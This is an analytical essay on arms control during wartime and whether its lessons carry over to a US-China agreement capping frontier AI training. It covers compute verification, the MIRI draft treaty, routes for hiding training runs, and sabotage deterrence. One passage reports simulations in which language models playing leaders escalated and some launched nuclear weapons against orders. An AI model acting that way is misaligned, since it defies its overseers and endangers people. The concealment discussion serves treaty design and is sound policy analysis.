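| Autonomous weapons talks | Some members at war | Nothing yet | No inspectors in the draft | Every member | Continued without a treaty |

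A success rate calculated from this list would be misleading, because historians write more about treaties and dramatic failures than about offers nobody answered. The attempts also influenced one another, as when SALT I made SALT II easier. A fairer sample would include proposals that went nowhere. In *The Institutional Design of Arms Control Agreements*, Kreps lists every arms control agreement proposed since 1945, whether or not anyone signed it, though this still leaves out ideas that governments never dared to propose.

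### Talks in 92 wars

The political scientist Eric Min recorded negotiations day by day in all interstate wars since 1816, instead of choosing famous cases. *Talking While Fighting* (Min, 2020) introduced the dataset, and the version in *Words of War* (Min, 2025) covers 92 wars fought between 1823 and 2003. Min used more than 350 sources, including diplomatic papers, histories and newspapers, to mark each of 36,834 days of war as having negotiations or not. Talks through a mediator count if the belligerents took part, but a chat in a UN corridor does not. Min found 189 rounds of talks, covering 17% of the days.

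About a quarter of the rounds of talks ended the war. Since 1945 warring parties have talked more often, but their talks have become a much weaker sign that peace is near. Min attributes this to outside pressure. A government that proposes talks risks looking weak, so without that pressure it will usually wait until the fighting has shown who is winning. After 1945, international organisations, laws and norms made it easier to accept talks and more embarrassing to refuse them, so governments that did not want a deal began to attend too.

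Talks that the belligerents sought themselves ended the war 34% of the time, compared with 14.5% for talks that outsiders pushed on them. Outsiders may push hardest in the wars that are most difficult to settle, so this difference doesn't prove that outside pressure makes talks fail.

Failed talks also change the war. Min found about 30% fewer battles on days with negotiations, which gives both armies time to reorganise. Comparing the 60 days before and after each failed round, Min also found that the fighting tended to shift in favour of the country that had been attacked, especially after the first failed round. The attacker usually starts the war better prepared, and a pause lets the defender catch up. Min repeated the test with randomly chosen dates and found no such shift, so the passage of time alone probably does not explain it. But governments do not choose the dates of real talks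 at random, and an attacker may agree to talk because its advance is already slowing.

The attacker can also be the side that wants a pause. In October 2022 Ukraine refused a Russian call for talks and a ceasefire because it expected Moscow to use the time to conscript and resupply. Min writes that Russian sources later confirmed this. *Negotiation as a tool of war* (McInerny, 2025) reports that Min also finds that failed talks tend to prolong wars.

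In Min's data, a clear trend on the battlefield predicts serious talks better than a stalemate does. This challenges the popular theory that a war becomes "ripe" for negotiation once both sides are stuck in a painful stalemate.

Min cannot observe what governments intended, and some of the talks that failed were surely sincere. The data also cover only talks about ending the fighting, so they exclude the February 1953 talks in which the two sides in Korea arranged to exchange sick and wounded prisoners, and would exclude most of the agreements in the table. A nine-hour pause to vaccinate children gives an army little chance to rearm, so the risk of insincere talks is greatest for broad or lengthy truces.

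### What an agreement costs the armed forces

In *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, Lamberth and Scharre propose a two-part test for limits on weapons. A limit is desirable to governments if the weapon's military value is low compared with its "horribleness", meaning how cruel, indiscriminate or destabilising it is. It is feasible if the rule is clear, governments can obey it and check that others do, and few countries have to agree. Governments have banned chemical weapons worldwide but not nuclear weapons, which are far more horrible, because nuclear weapons are much more useful to the states that own them.

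Lamberth and Scharre conclude that a rule armies can break by accident is hard to keep. Germany and Britain at first tried to spare each other's cities in the Second World War, but in August 1940 German bombers strayed off target and hit central London. Britain bombed Berlin in return, Hitler launched the Blitz, and the restraint ended. Lamberth and Scharre also find that complete bans have held up better in wartime than rules allowing a weapon in some circumstances, and that it has made little difference whether an agreement was legally binding.

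The closest thing to a necessary condition is that the agreement puts neither side at much of a military disadvantage. Warring parties exchanged prisoners and paused fighting for vaccinations because neither army lost much by it. They refused to give up gas in 1918 or strikes on energy infrastructure in 2025 and 2026 because these were helping them fight.

The INF Treaty and the Syrian deal are the main counter-examples, because both removed weapons that mattered to their owners. But the superpowers kept many other nuclear weapons, and Bashar al-Assad agreed to avoid an American attack. Whether a state will sign an agreement therefore depends on how much it would lose by doing so, compared with the likely alternative.

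Put that way, the condition is close to a truism, since no government willingly signs a deal it thinks will leave it worse off. It is informative only if someone can judge a weapon's value before seeing whether governments gave it up. Legro's work on the Second World War meets this requirement by using armies' prewar beliefs about gas and bombing.

Agreements are easier to reach when the parties are not directly at war with each other, but this is not essential. Britain and Germany made deals about prisoners while fighting each other on the Western Front, whereas the United States and China, at peace, spent months quarrelling over a pandemic ceasefire. Avoiding direct war may matter more for agreements that limit what countries build or own. None of the 21 attempts produced a lasting new limit of this kind between countries at war with each other. The closest was the short-lived freeze on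 Iran's nuclear programme in the June 2026 memorandum.

### Inspections that reveal too much

Many arms control agreements have no inspectors. *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, by Wan, Tefera and colleagues, sorts 128 agreements from 1817 to 2021 using a database at Uppsala University. Nearly 40% of them provide no oversight: no independent checks, no reports by the parties and no procedure for raising concerns. Governments concluded 17 agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the 2000s.

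The 40% figure describes what treaties provide for, not what governments can find out. A treaty without inspectors may still be easy to check from outside, as the 1963 test ban was. The categories are also rather loose. Wan and colleagues include SALT among the achievements of an era of independent inspection, but the two superpowers used their own satellites to check compliance.

Wan and colleagues conclude that verification requires mutual trust at a time when both sides feel very vulnerable. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue instead that a country doesn't need trust if monitoring is good enough for it to catch cheating at once and respond. They see the real obstacle as the trade-off between proving compliance and revealing targets. Iran now faces this trade-off.

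In the model, one state might arm in secret and another monitors it. In each period, everyone finds out if the secret programme succeeds, and monitoring may still detect it if it fails. If the programme has a 10% chance of success and monitoring detects half of failed attempts, the overall chance of discovery is 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.9, or 55%. Detecting 90% of failed attempts raises this to 91%. The deal holds if the chance of discovery, multiplied by what the cheat would lose when the deal ended, is at least as large as the expected gain from arming minus the cost of arming. The deal therefore requires a minimum level of monitoring.

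An agreement with inspectors is possible only if the access needed to deter cheating is less than the access that would lead the monitoring state to break the deal. Inspectors learn about more than compliance, so each increase in access improves the monitoring state's prospects in a war. Beyond some point, that state would do better to attack or build up its own forces than to keep the deal. If inspectors learned only whether the other side was complying, some level of inspection would always be enough, however tempting it was to cheat.

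Coe and Vaynman use this trade-off to explain several puzzles:

- Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships but not armies or aircraft. Spies could watch a battleship under construction for years. To check an army, inspectors would have had to enter depots, and Britain feared they would show France how little it had to fight with.
- Saddam Hussein's Special Security Office hid Iraq's weapons programmes and also protected Saddam. Inspectors could not investigate it without learning how to get at him, so Iraq obstructed them even after it had suspended the programmes.
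- An American proposal of 1964 to freeze missile numbers failed, but SALT I succeeded eight years later, partly because satellites had improved enough to replace inspectors.
- Negotiators of the INF Treaty found a sensor that could tell whether a missile leaving a factory was of a banned type without revealing the design of permitted ones.

These examples come from three settings that Coe and Vaynman picked because they differed widely. Together they account for almost 40% of the world's arming over the past two centuries, but they provide few independent cases. Other scholars put more weight on domestic politics. Coe and Vaynman reply that domestic hawks would have less to object to if governments could accept stricter inspections.

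War probably makes inspection harder to agree on. Countries need more of it, because a hidden weapon is worth more to a country that is fighting, but they will accept less, because an enemy can bomb what its inspectors find. The inspections that countries at war with each other have accepted were of places that held few military secrets, such as grain ships and Antarctic research stations.

Negotiators have some room to adjust how inspections work. The Alva Myrdal Centre (2026) points out that inspection systems differ in how intrusive they are, who employs the inspectors, and whether visits are automatic or on request. Coe and Vaynman suggest that a third party could do the inspecting and report only whether a country was complying. Both sides would have to trust the third party to keep everything else secret, and the CIA's use of UN inspections to spy on Iraq gives them reason to doubt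 that it would.

An agreement can include intrusive checks, as the INF Treaty did. A limit seems to need some way of detecting serious cheating if it is to last when a country could gain by breaking it. But countries can sign a limit without one, as the Soviet Union did with the Biological Weapons Convention.

### Catching cheats quickly

Lamberth and Scharre call reciprocity essential, citing James Morrow's study of the laws of war in 48 interstate wars from 1900 to 1991. Morrow found that when one side broke a rule, the other almost always did too, and he concluded that "unilateral restraint is rare".

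A simple repeated game shows why it matters how quickly cheating is detected. Suppose two rivals decide every month whether to keep to a limit. Each gets *R* in a month when both keep to it. A country that cheats gets *T* a month, which is higher, until the other side catches it *k* months later. After that, neither keeps to the limit, and each gets *P* a month, the lowest of the three. Let *δ*, between 0 and 1, be the weight a government gives to next month compared with this one.

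Keeping the deal forever is worth *R*/(1 − *δ*). Cheating is worth [*T*(1 − *δ*^*k*) + *Pδ*^*k*]/(1 − *δ*), because the cheat gets *T* for *k* months and *P* from then on. Keeping the deal is at least as good if

*δ*^*k* ≥ (*T* − *R*)/(*T* − *P*)

If *T* is 5, *R* is 3 and *P* is 1, the right-hand side is 2/4. If it takes one month to catch a cheat, restraint holds as long as *δ* is at least 0.5. If war raises *T*, the gain from cheating, to 9, the right-hand side becomes 6/8 and *δ* has to be at least 0.75. If detection also takes two months, *δ* has to be at least about 0.87, the square root of 0.75. A government with a *δ* of 0.8 would therefore keep the deal in wartime if it expected to be caught within a month, but would cheat if it expected detection to take two months.

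In war, a leader who may not survive the year cares less about the future, which lowers *δ* and makes cheating more likely. But war can also make a breakdown more frightening, which lowers *P*. If *P* falls from 1 to −1 while *T* stays at 9, the minimum *δ* for one-month detection drops from 0.75 to 0.6. Fear of gas attacks on cities probably had this effect in the Second World War.

The payoffs are invented, and the model leaves out much of what makes real agreements fail. It assumes that countries eventually detect all cheating and never mistake an accident for cheating. Britain made that mistake in 1940. The model also assumes that the victim can still retaliate, which would be false if cheating produced a decisive weapon. The formula shows only when restraint is possible. Two governments that meet its condition may still fail to agree on terms, or never start because each expects the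 other to cheat.

When belligerents agree not to use something that would help them against each other, each side seems to need the ability to retaliate quickly if the other breaks the agreement. Smallpox eradication did not require this, because neither superpower gained if the other stopped donating vaccine. Syria could not retaliate in kind against the United States, although the United States could punish Syria by carrying out the strike it had called off. The ability to retaliate is not enough by itself, since Russia and Ukraine both had it during the energy truces, which failed anyway.

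### Few parties and a go-between

Agreements are easier when few countries have to consent, but the number of countries does not determine the outcome. Lamberth and Scharre think the Cold War helped arms control because only two superpowers really had to agree. Smallpox eradication succeeded even though it required the help of every infected country. In 2026, the United States and Iran failed to reach an agreement that only the two of them had to sign.

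Negotiators can also reduce the number of necessary parties by going ahead without the countries that refuse. Wan and colleagues recommend the approach that produced the 2008 ban on cluster munitions. The ban's supporters committed to a goal in advance, set a two-year deadline and allowed voting, so no country had a veto. They got 111 signatures, but the United States, Russia and China did not sign, and both Russia and Ukraine have used cluster munitions in their war. Having fewer parties helps, but an agreement still has to include the countries whose behaviour it is meant to change.

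Go-betweens are also helpful but not necessary, and they help mostly when they have a practical job to do. Washington and Moscow negotiated SALT I without one. Min advises outside powers to be available and make communication easier instead of constantly pressing for talks. President Theodore Roosevelt mediated the end of the Russo-Japanese War in 1905, but Min counts those talks as ones the belligerents sought themselves, because Japan had quietly asked Roosevelt to step in.

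### Leaders who refuse to wait

Linkage may be harder to resist now than it was during the Cold War. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* argues that the fear of catastrophe that drove negotiators then has faded, which leaves less to counter the temptation to bargain for concessions on other issues.

New agreements in wartime seem to need leaders who can resist making them conditional on other disputes. Leonid Brezhnev received Richard Nixon while American mines lay in Haiphong harbour, and Israel allowed vaccinations in Gaza without first getting its hostages back. Jimmy Carter could not get SALT II through the Senate after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. Existing agreements depend on this much less. Carter and Ronald Reagan observed most of SALT II's limits although the Senate never approved it.

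Restraint in the use of gas during the Second World War is a different kind of counter-example, because it might have broken down in 1944 if Winston Churchill had overruled his military chiefs.

In another Alva Myrdal Centre analysis (2026), domestic politics is the "binding constraint" on arms control, and the question is whether anyone at home is willing to make sacrifices to keep an agreement. A leader who can make a deal over the objections of opponents at home can often leave it even if others there support it. Donald Trump left the 2015 Iran nuclear deal while Iran was complying with it, and he did not need a vote in Congress to do so.

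## Whether those conditions hold for frontier AI

Frontier AI meets some of these conditions better than nuclear weapons did in the 1960s. Two governments matter far more than any others, a few companies control the supply of chips, and satellites can see the largest data centres. Frontier AI meets the other conditions less well than nuclear weapons did. Its military value is rising, it changes faster than diplomats usually negotiate, and neither Washington nor Beijing has shown that it fears losing control of AI enough to slow down.

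### What would armies give up?

A cap on frontier models would leave much of the AI now used on the battlefield unaffected. The software that steers a Ukrainian or Russian drone despite jamming has to run on the drone itself, so it is tiny compared with a frontier model.

Frontier models matter more for hacking, intelligence and command. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes partnerships between American defence contractors and leading AI companies. It also describes a programme in which the Pentagon uses AI to sort battlefield information for commanders and plans to include nuclear command and control.

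In November 2025 the AI company Anthropic disclosed that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used the company's coding tool to automate 80% to 90% of a spying campaign. The group targeted about 30 organisations and broke into roughly four. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that a newer model had found thousands of previously unknown flaws in operating systems and browsers. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, ask why a rival that could soon exploit such flaws would want meaningful limits.

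A cap would let each side keep the models it already has, so it is closer to the SALT I freeze than to the 1918 appeal against gas. But a missile silo built in 1972 was still useful ten years later, while an AI model can be outdated within a year. A country that kept to a cap while its rival cheated would therefore fall behind much faster than under SALT I, so it would need better verification.

### A small lead and few parties

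In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) estimates that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian group that wants a halt to frontier development, published a similar estimate in 2025. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimate in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If only the United States and China paused, someone else would probably catch up in a couple of years.

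A freeze is easier to accept when the two sides are nearly level. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put dangerous nuclear activities under international control. The Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to cement American dominance, according to research summarised in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025). An American lead of seven months gives China less reason to resent a freeze, but it also makes cheating more rewarding, because less than a year of secret work could put China in front.

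Few companies would need to comply. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, thought that rules for the largest training runs could focus on five to ten. The chip supply chain is also narrower than the one for nuclear material. Each type of dual-use nuclear equipment under international export controls has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, but many steps in making AI chips have only one to three. ASML in the Netherlands is the only maker of the most advanced chip-printing machines, three companies make the specialized memory AI chips need, and TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all of the most advanced processors.

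Taiwan is a difficult case because China claims it, the United States arms it, and an agreement to track new chips would need inspectors in its factories. Scher and colleagues suggest copying the arrangement that covers Taiwan's nuclear plants. Taiwan is not a party to the nuclear non-proliferation treaty, but it accepts IAEA inspections under a three-way agreement with the agency and the United States. That could work in peacetime, but Taiwan is also the most likely place for a war between the United States and China, the two countries that matter most to an AI agreement.

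### Do the leaders fear the same thing?

Many AI scientists take the risk of an AI catastrophe seriously. In a 2023 survey of researchers who had published at top AI conferences, 38% gave at least a 10% chance that AI better than humans at every task would lead to an outcome as bad as human extinction. Finke reports that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind said in early 2026 that they would favour slower AI development but doubted that an international agreement was feasible.

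Governments have moved much less. Vice-President JD Vance told a Paris summit in February 2025, "I'm not here this morning to talk about AI safety". Donald Trump and Xi Jinping have since talked about minimum guardrails and human control, but neither has offered to limit development. Scher and colleagues concede that as of 2025 neither government was worried enough to accept a halt.

Consensus about AI risk is the condition furthest from being met, but it is also the one that could change fastest. Hatz finds that researchers often contrast today's disagreement about AI risk with the reaction to the bombing of Hiroshima. A serious AI accident might produce a similar consensus, or it might start a quarrel over blame, as COVID-19 did.

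### Checking a large training run

Training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of specialised chips working together for weeks or months. Researchers usually count these chips in "H100-equivalents", after a widely used Nvidia chip, and measure training in floating-point operations (FLOP), or individual arithmetic steps. OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train.

**Satellites** can find large data centres. A site with 10,000 H100s gives off about 10 megawatts (MW) of heat and needs large cooling equipment, which looks odd on a building of only 2,000 square metres. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites a test in which an automated classifier found every data centre above 10 MW in its sample and missed every one below that. A site with 1,000 H100s can use the same kind of cooling units as a hospital or hotel, and one with 100 fits inside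 a shipping container.

**Electricity use** is a second clue. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), 100,000 H100 chips draw about 130 MW. Data centres use power steadily day and night, but so do aluminium smelters, chemical plants and cryptocurrency mines, so someone has to visit the site to tell them apart. A determined government could also hide its own power source, since the reactors on some aircraft carriers produce up to a few hundred megawatts.

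**Chip records** show who bought the hardware. The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace much of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. New chips are easier to follow because inspectors can start at the factory.

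**On-site inspection** can reveal what the chips are doing. Inspectors would count them, install tamper-proof cameras, measure power use and network traffic, and rerun some of the declared computations to see whether the results match. Training needs much faster connections between chips than running a finished model does, so slow cables can prevent training while still letting finished models run. If inspectors still cannot tell what the chips are doing, they can have them switched off, which is easy to confirm. In 2025, chips that could reliably report their own activity were two to five years away.

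**People** talk. Leading AI companies employ around 5,000 researchers, and a large secret project would also need builders, engineers and suppliers.

How much these methods achieve depends on where the cap is set. In this table, the times to reach 10^24 FLOP come from Scher and colleagues, and the times for 10^26 FLOP are those figures multiplied by 100.

| Hidden site, in H100-equivalents | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Time to 10^26 FLOP | How visible it is |
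|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Under 3 hours | 12 days | Very hard to hide |
| 10,000 | Just over a day | 4 months | Usually visible unless someone conceals it |
| 1,000 | 12 days | 3 years | Looks like an ordinary building |
| 100 | 4 months | 32 years | Fits in a container |
| 16 | 2 years | 200 years | Almost invisible |

Satellites and chip records could be the main way to verify a cap of 10^26 FLOP, because a site small enough to pass as an ordinary building would need years to exceed it. The same site would exceed a cap of 10^24 FLOP in under two weeks, so verifying the lower cap would also require inspectors and informants. The lower cap is safer if everyone obeys it.

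### What the checks miss

Deliberate concealment makes all of this harder. Koopmanschap and Barten think outsiders could not rule out a hidden site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, though one at the top of that range would be difficult to conceal. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) examines the extreme case of a government putting 100,000 H100s on the seabed. It finds this technically possible, but large training runs need a lot of hands-on repairs, and satellite monitoring of shipyards and cable-laying vessels would probably reveal the construction or the maintenance.

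Developers can also spread training over many small sites. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) warns that the growing success of this method makes violations harder to detect, although a secret network of thousands of machines would probably need many accomplices, any of whom could expose it.

Better algorithms are a bigger problem because they make training runs smaller and harder for inspectors to find. The computing needed to reach a given level of ability has fallen about threefold a year, and chips do about 1.6 times as much work per watt each year. If both trends continue, the power needed will fall by a factor of 4.8 a year. A training run that draws 130 MW today would draw 27 MW next year and less than 6 MW the year after, which is too little for satellites to spot reliably.

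Finally, a thief who copies a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, gets the model without a training run. No one can recall models that companies have already published. A cap on training also does little to limit how people use existing models, for example to speed up AI research. In August 2025 Scher and colleagues thought that existing models were not obviously good enough at research for this to matter much, but newer models make that judgement doubtful.

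Fujimoto and Benz point to a deeper difference from nuclear inspections, which rely on physical measurements that any trained expert can repeat. There is no comparable test for whether an AI model will be dangerous. A compute cap avoids the question by limiting something inspectors can count, but compute is only a rough guide to the danger.

### The MIRI draft

MIRI's proposal is a complete draft treaty with fifteen articles. Its aim is to prevent superintelligence until someone knows how to build it safely, which could take decades. The main rules are:

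- Nobody may train a new model with more than 10^24 FLOP, or use more than 10^23 to train an existing one further. The limit for new models is lower than what DeepSeek, a Chinese company, used for its R1 model in January 2025.
- Training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site.
- Any cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents, worth about $500,000 in 2025, has to be in a declared and monitored facility within 120 days. An appendix is less optimistic and expects the smallest clusters to take two years to register.
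- Research on better training methods, decentralised training and more efficient AI chips stops or comes under supervision.

People could go on using existing models, and regulators could exempt narrow uses such as medicine and self-driving cars.

The United States and China would run the agreement through a council on which each has a veto. If a member suspects a secret site, the host country must admit inspectors within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year. But the council must first approve each inspection unanimously, and the draft makes no exception for a council member under suspicion, so either the United States or China could block a surprise inspection of itself.

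Enforcement starts with sanctions. If these fail, any member may take "Protective Actions", which include cyber sabotage and military strikes on AI hardware. Other members promise not to treat such attacks as aggression, and the council reviews each one afterwards.

None of the fifteen articles covers a war between members, although a war would trigger several at once. Inspectors would go home, so nobody could approve new training runs, and members would have to switch off any chips that could not be verified. New START's limits stayed in place without inspectors, but these limits would become stricter when the inspectors left. That makes sense if the main danger is secret training, but a government at war would be very unlikely to switch off data centres that its army and economy relied on. The clause on Protective Actions would also give each side a legal argument for bombing the other's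 data centres.

MIRI does not expect governments to accept the draft soon and suggests working up to it in stages, starting with joint declarations, hotlines and advance notice of large training runs.

### When should limits end?

The MIRI draft has no end date. It would lift its restrictions once researchers had a record of solving safety problems over several years and broadly agreed that their methods worked. Finke thinks that governments will want clearer terms for ending the restrictions before they sign, and finds little help in earlier arms and environmental treaties, which include rules for withdrawal but do not define when their goals have been met.

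Finke considers several tests. A fixed date is easy to verify but has nothing to do with whether AI has become safe. A judgement by experts would be more accurate, but governments might not accept it. Finke therefore recommends a five-year agreement, during which a new organisation works out the conditions for relaxing the limits. If the parties cannot agree on those conditions in time, they can extend the agreement by two years or let it end.

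A fixed term is a weakness in wartime. New START expired while Russia was fighting Ukraine because keeping it in force required a new agreement, and an AI treaty whose fifth year fell during a crisis could end the same way. A known end date also encourages cheating as it approaches, because a violator has little left to lose. An agreement of unlimited duration stays in force unless its parties act to end it, which has helped the Antarctic Treaty survive two wars.

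Finke and MIRI also disagree about how much notice a country should give before withdrawing. Finke recommends four months, because one company has built a frontier data centre in about that time and the members would need to respond if an outsider did the same. MIRI wants twelve months, during which the departing country gives up or disables its AI chips. Neither proposal stops a country from leaving because of a war. Under the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons, a withdrawal by a country at war takes effect only after the war ends. But no nuclear power has joined that treaty, and Ukraine has suspended its participation in the landmine ban, which has a similar rule.

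### Four agreements in three wars

The comparison below is an inference from the historical cases, not evidence, because the United States and China have never negotiated over AI during any of these wars. It covers four hypothetical agreements: a channel for reporting AI incidents, a binding promise that no AI system may authorise a nuclear launch, a high compute cap with inspectors, and a full halt like MIRI's.

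| Agreement | US-China proxy war | Chinese blockade of Taiwan | Direct US-China war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident channel | Could be opened, signed and kept | Hard to open; could be kept if the two had agreed on this beforehand | Could be opened or kept through a neutral country, for a few kinds of warning |
| No AI authority over nuclear launch | Could be signed and kept | Could be kept, and perhaps signed | Could be kept, but probably not signed |
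| Inspected compute cap | Talks could open; signing needs better relations elsewhere; limits could outlast inspections | Could not be signed; limits might last for some months without inspectors | Could be neither signed nor kept |
| Full halt | Talks could open; signing needs both leaders to fear losing control of AI | Very unlikely to be signed; an existing halt would be fragile | Could be neither signed nor kept, except perhaps after an AI disaster that hurt both |

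The Moscow summit of 1972 is the best guide to negotiating during a proxy war, because the United States and China also have a great deal of trade to lose. But an American president could hardly sign an agreement in the weeks after a Chinese-backed invasion.

A blockade of Taiwan would weaken an inspected cap even if neither side wanted to break it. Inspectors could not reach TSMC's factories, and few new chips could leave the island. The shortage would slow AI development for a time but also make both governments more protective of the chips they had. The incident channel would be most useful in this crisis, but Beijing might cut it off, as it did military contacts in 2022.

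In a direct war, data centres that served the armed forces would be targets, and no inspector could safely visit them. The promise to keep people in control of nuclear launches has better prospects because each government wants to control its own weapons anyway. But a government expecting a strike on its leaders might let a machine decide so that it could still retaliate. Fujimoto and Benz describe simulations in which language models played military and political leaders. The models tended to escalate, and some launched nuclear weapons against orders. These were games with older models, but the results give generals a self-interested reason to keep people in charge.

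The blockade column is the least certain because a blockade could resemble a tense trade dispute or the first day of a world war, and the two governments might disagree about which it was.

### Would China cheat?

Dodge and Hochberg expect American companies to obey a treaty because courts would enforce it, but they expect the Communist Party to make sure that Chinese companies did not. They cite German violations of the Treaty of Versailles and Soviet violations of nuclear agreements. They also call verification almost impossible, because the same model can draft both a legal brief and a phishing campaign. They say the AI model Claude largely wrote the section that makes this argument. They propose instead that the United States and its allies deny China chips, cloud access, software and talent.

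The legal asymmetry is a good reason to reject any cap that relies on declarations alone. But the legal brief example is about how people use a model, while a training cap limits how developers make one. The Versailles example is also weaker evidence against verification than it seems, because Dodge and Hochberg themselves say that other governments knew about the German violations and chose not to act.

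Their alternative, an embargo, depends on the same ability to track chips. They describe a smuggling case in Singapore and at least eleven Chinese organisations that sought restricted chips through cloud services, and conclude that current controls are widely evaded. If the United States cannot track chips well enough to verify a treaty, it will also struggle to enforce an embargo. But an embargo can do some good even if some chips get through, while one large undetected violation could ruin a treaty.

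### The winner need not keep its word

AI may make the commitment problem worse than it was for earlier weapons. In *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, Oscar Delaney argues that the first country to build superintelligence would more likely than not gain a decisive advantage over all others, and could then break its earlier promises without punishment. A reader who had studied the question put the chance of such an advantage below 10%, because even superintelligence would struggle to disarm a nuclear power reliably.

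The argument both supports and undermines a cap. A cap that both sides could verify would prevent the sudden shift in power that makes an early attack tempting. But the more decisive the advantage at stake, the more a country gains by breaking the cap, and the faster its rival has to detect the cheating.

Some proposals are meant to make cheating physically difficult. Scher and colleagues mention installing kill switches that would let the United States and China shut down each other's data centres, and placing important AI hardware in third countries. Like the prisoners that Britain and Germany held in 1917, these measures would give each side something to lose by cheating. In a war, however, a kill switch in an enemy's data centres would be a weapon that armies would want to use on the first day. Hardware in a neutral country would be safer for both sides.

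### Data centres as targets

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose deterrence by sabotage, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one country raced to build superintelligence, its rivals would disable the project, and because countries would know this, none would try.

Sabotage cannot replace verification, because a government has to know how far along its rival's AI development is before it can decide to strike, and satellites cannot show that. Bombing a data centre in China or the United States would also mean attacking a nuclear power. In a direct war, the threat of sabotage would deter much less, because both sides would already be attacking whatever they could reach.

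The possibility of sabotage also makes countries less willing to accept inspections. MIRI's draft would gather chips into fewer places, partly so that others could disable them if necessary. After the bombing of Iran's nuclear plants, a government might well see a register of its data centres as a target list. Declaring the largest sites adds little risk, because satellites can already find them. Declaring smaller sites, and showing inspectors which ones are used for military work, would reveal much more. A promise not to attack declared sites, like the one between India and Pakistan, would help, but MIRI's clause on Protective Actions conflicts with such a promise.

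### How far the nuclear comparison goes

Critics argue that nuclear history is a poor guide to AI because governments developed nuclear weapons, which are physical objects, over decades. AI is mostly software, private companies lead its development, and it can change substantially during a single negotiation. Hatz, who reviewed 43 works that draw lessons from nuclear history, accepts these differences but thinks the comparison is still useful as a source of concepts such as deterrence and stability, and for showing what is likely to fail. For example, many of the works conclude that simply copying the IAEA would not work for AI.

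The nuclear comparison is strongest for hardware and weakest for algorithms and published models, which have no real nuclear equivalent. One study in the review argues that governments could make AI verification about as manageable as nuclear verification if they focused on chips and prepared the methods early. Fujimoto and Benz, who favour AI arms control, think it may be too early for formal limits and recommend starting with steps that help each side understand the other's military AI.

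### Does racing defeat itself?

Dodge and Hochberg conclude that the United States should go as fast as it can. *The Manhattan Trap*, by Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman, argues that racing defeats its own purpose. The case for racing assumes that superintelligence would give the winner overwhelming power. If so, rivals have a strong reason to attack before the race ends, and developers in a hurry are more likely to lose control of what they build. Even a winner who avoided both dangers would hold enough power to threaten democracy at home. The paper concludes that both countries would do better to hold back together, provided each could be confident that the other was doing so.

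Whether a government agrees depends on how likely and how bad it thinks a disaster would be. Suppose a country values winning the race at 10 and mutual restraint at 6, and is certain to win if it races and no disaster occurs. If it values a disaster at 0, racing is the better bet as long as the chance of disaster is below 40%. If it values a disaster at −20, racing is better only below about 13%. The numbers are invented, but they show how two reasonable leaders could reach opposite conclusions from the same forecast.

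The argument is weaker for leaders who do not believe in superintelligence. They would see AI as another useful technology, and a cap would limit their growth and military power without preventing any disaster they feared. Leaders who found the argument convincing would still need a way to check that their rival was keeping to the cap.
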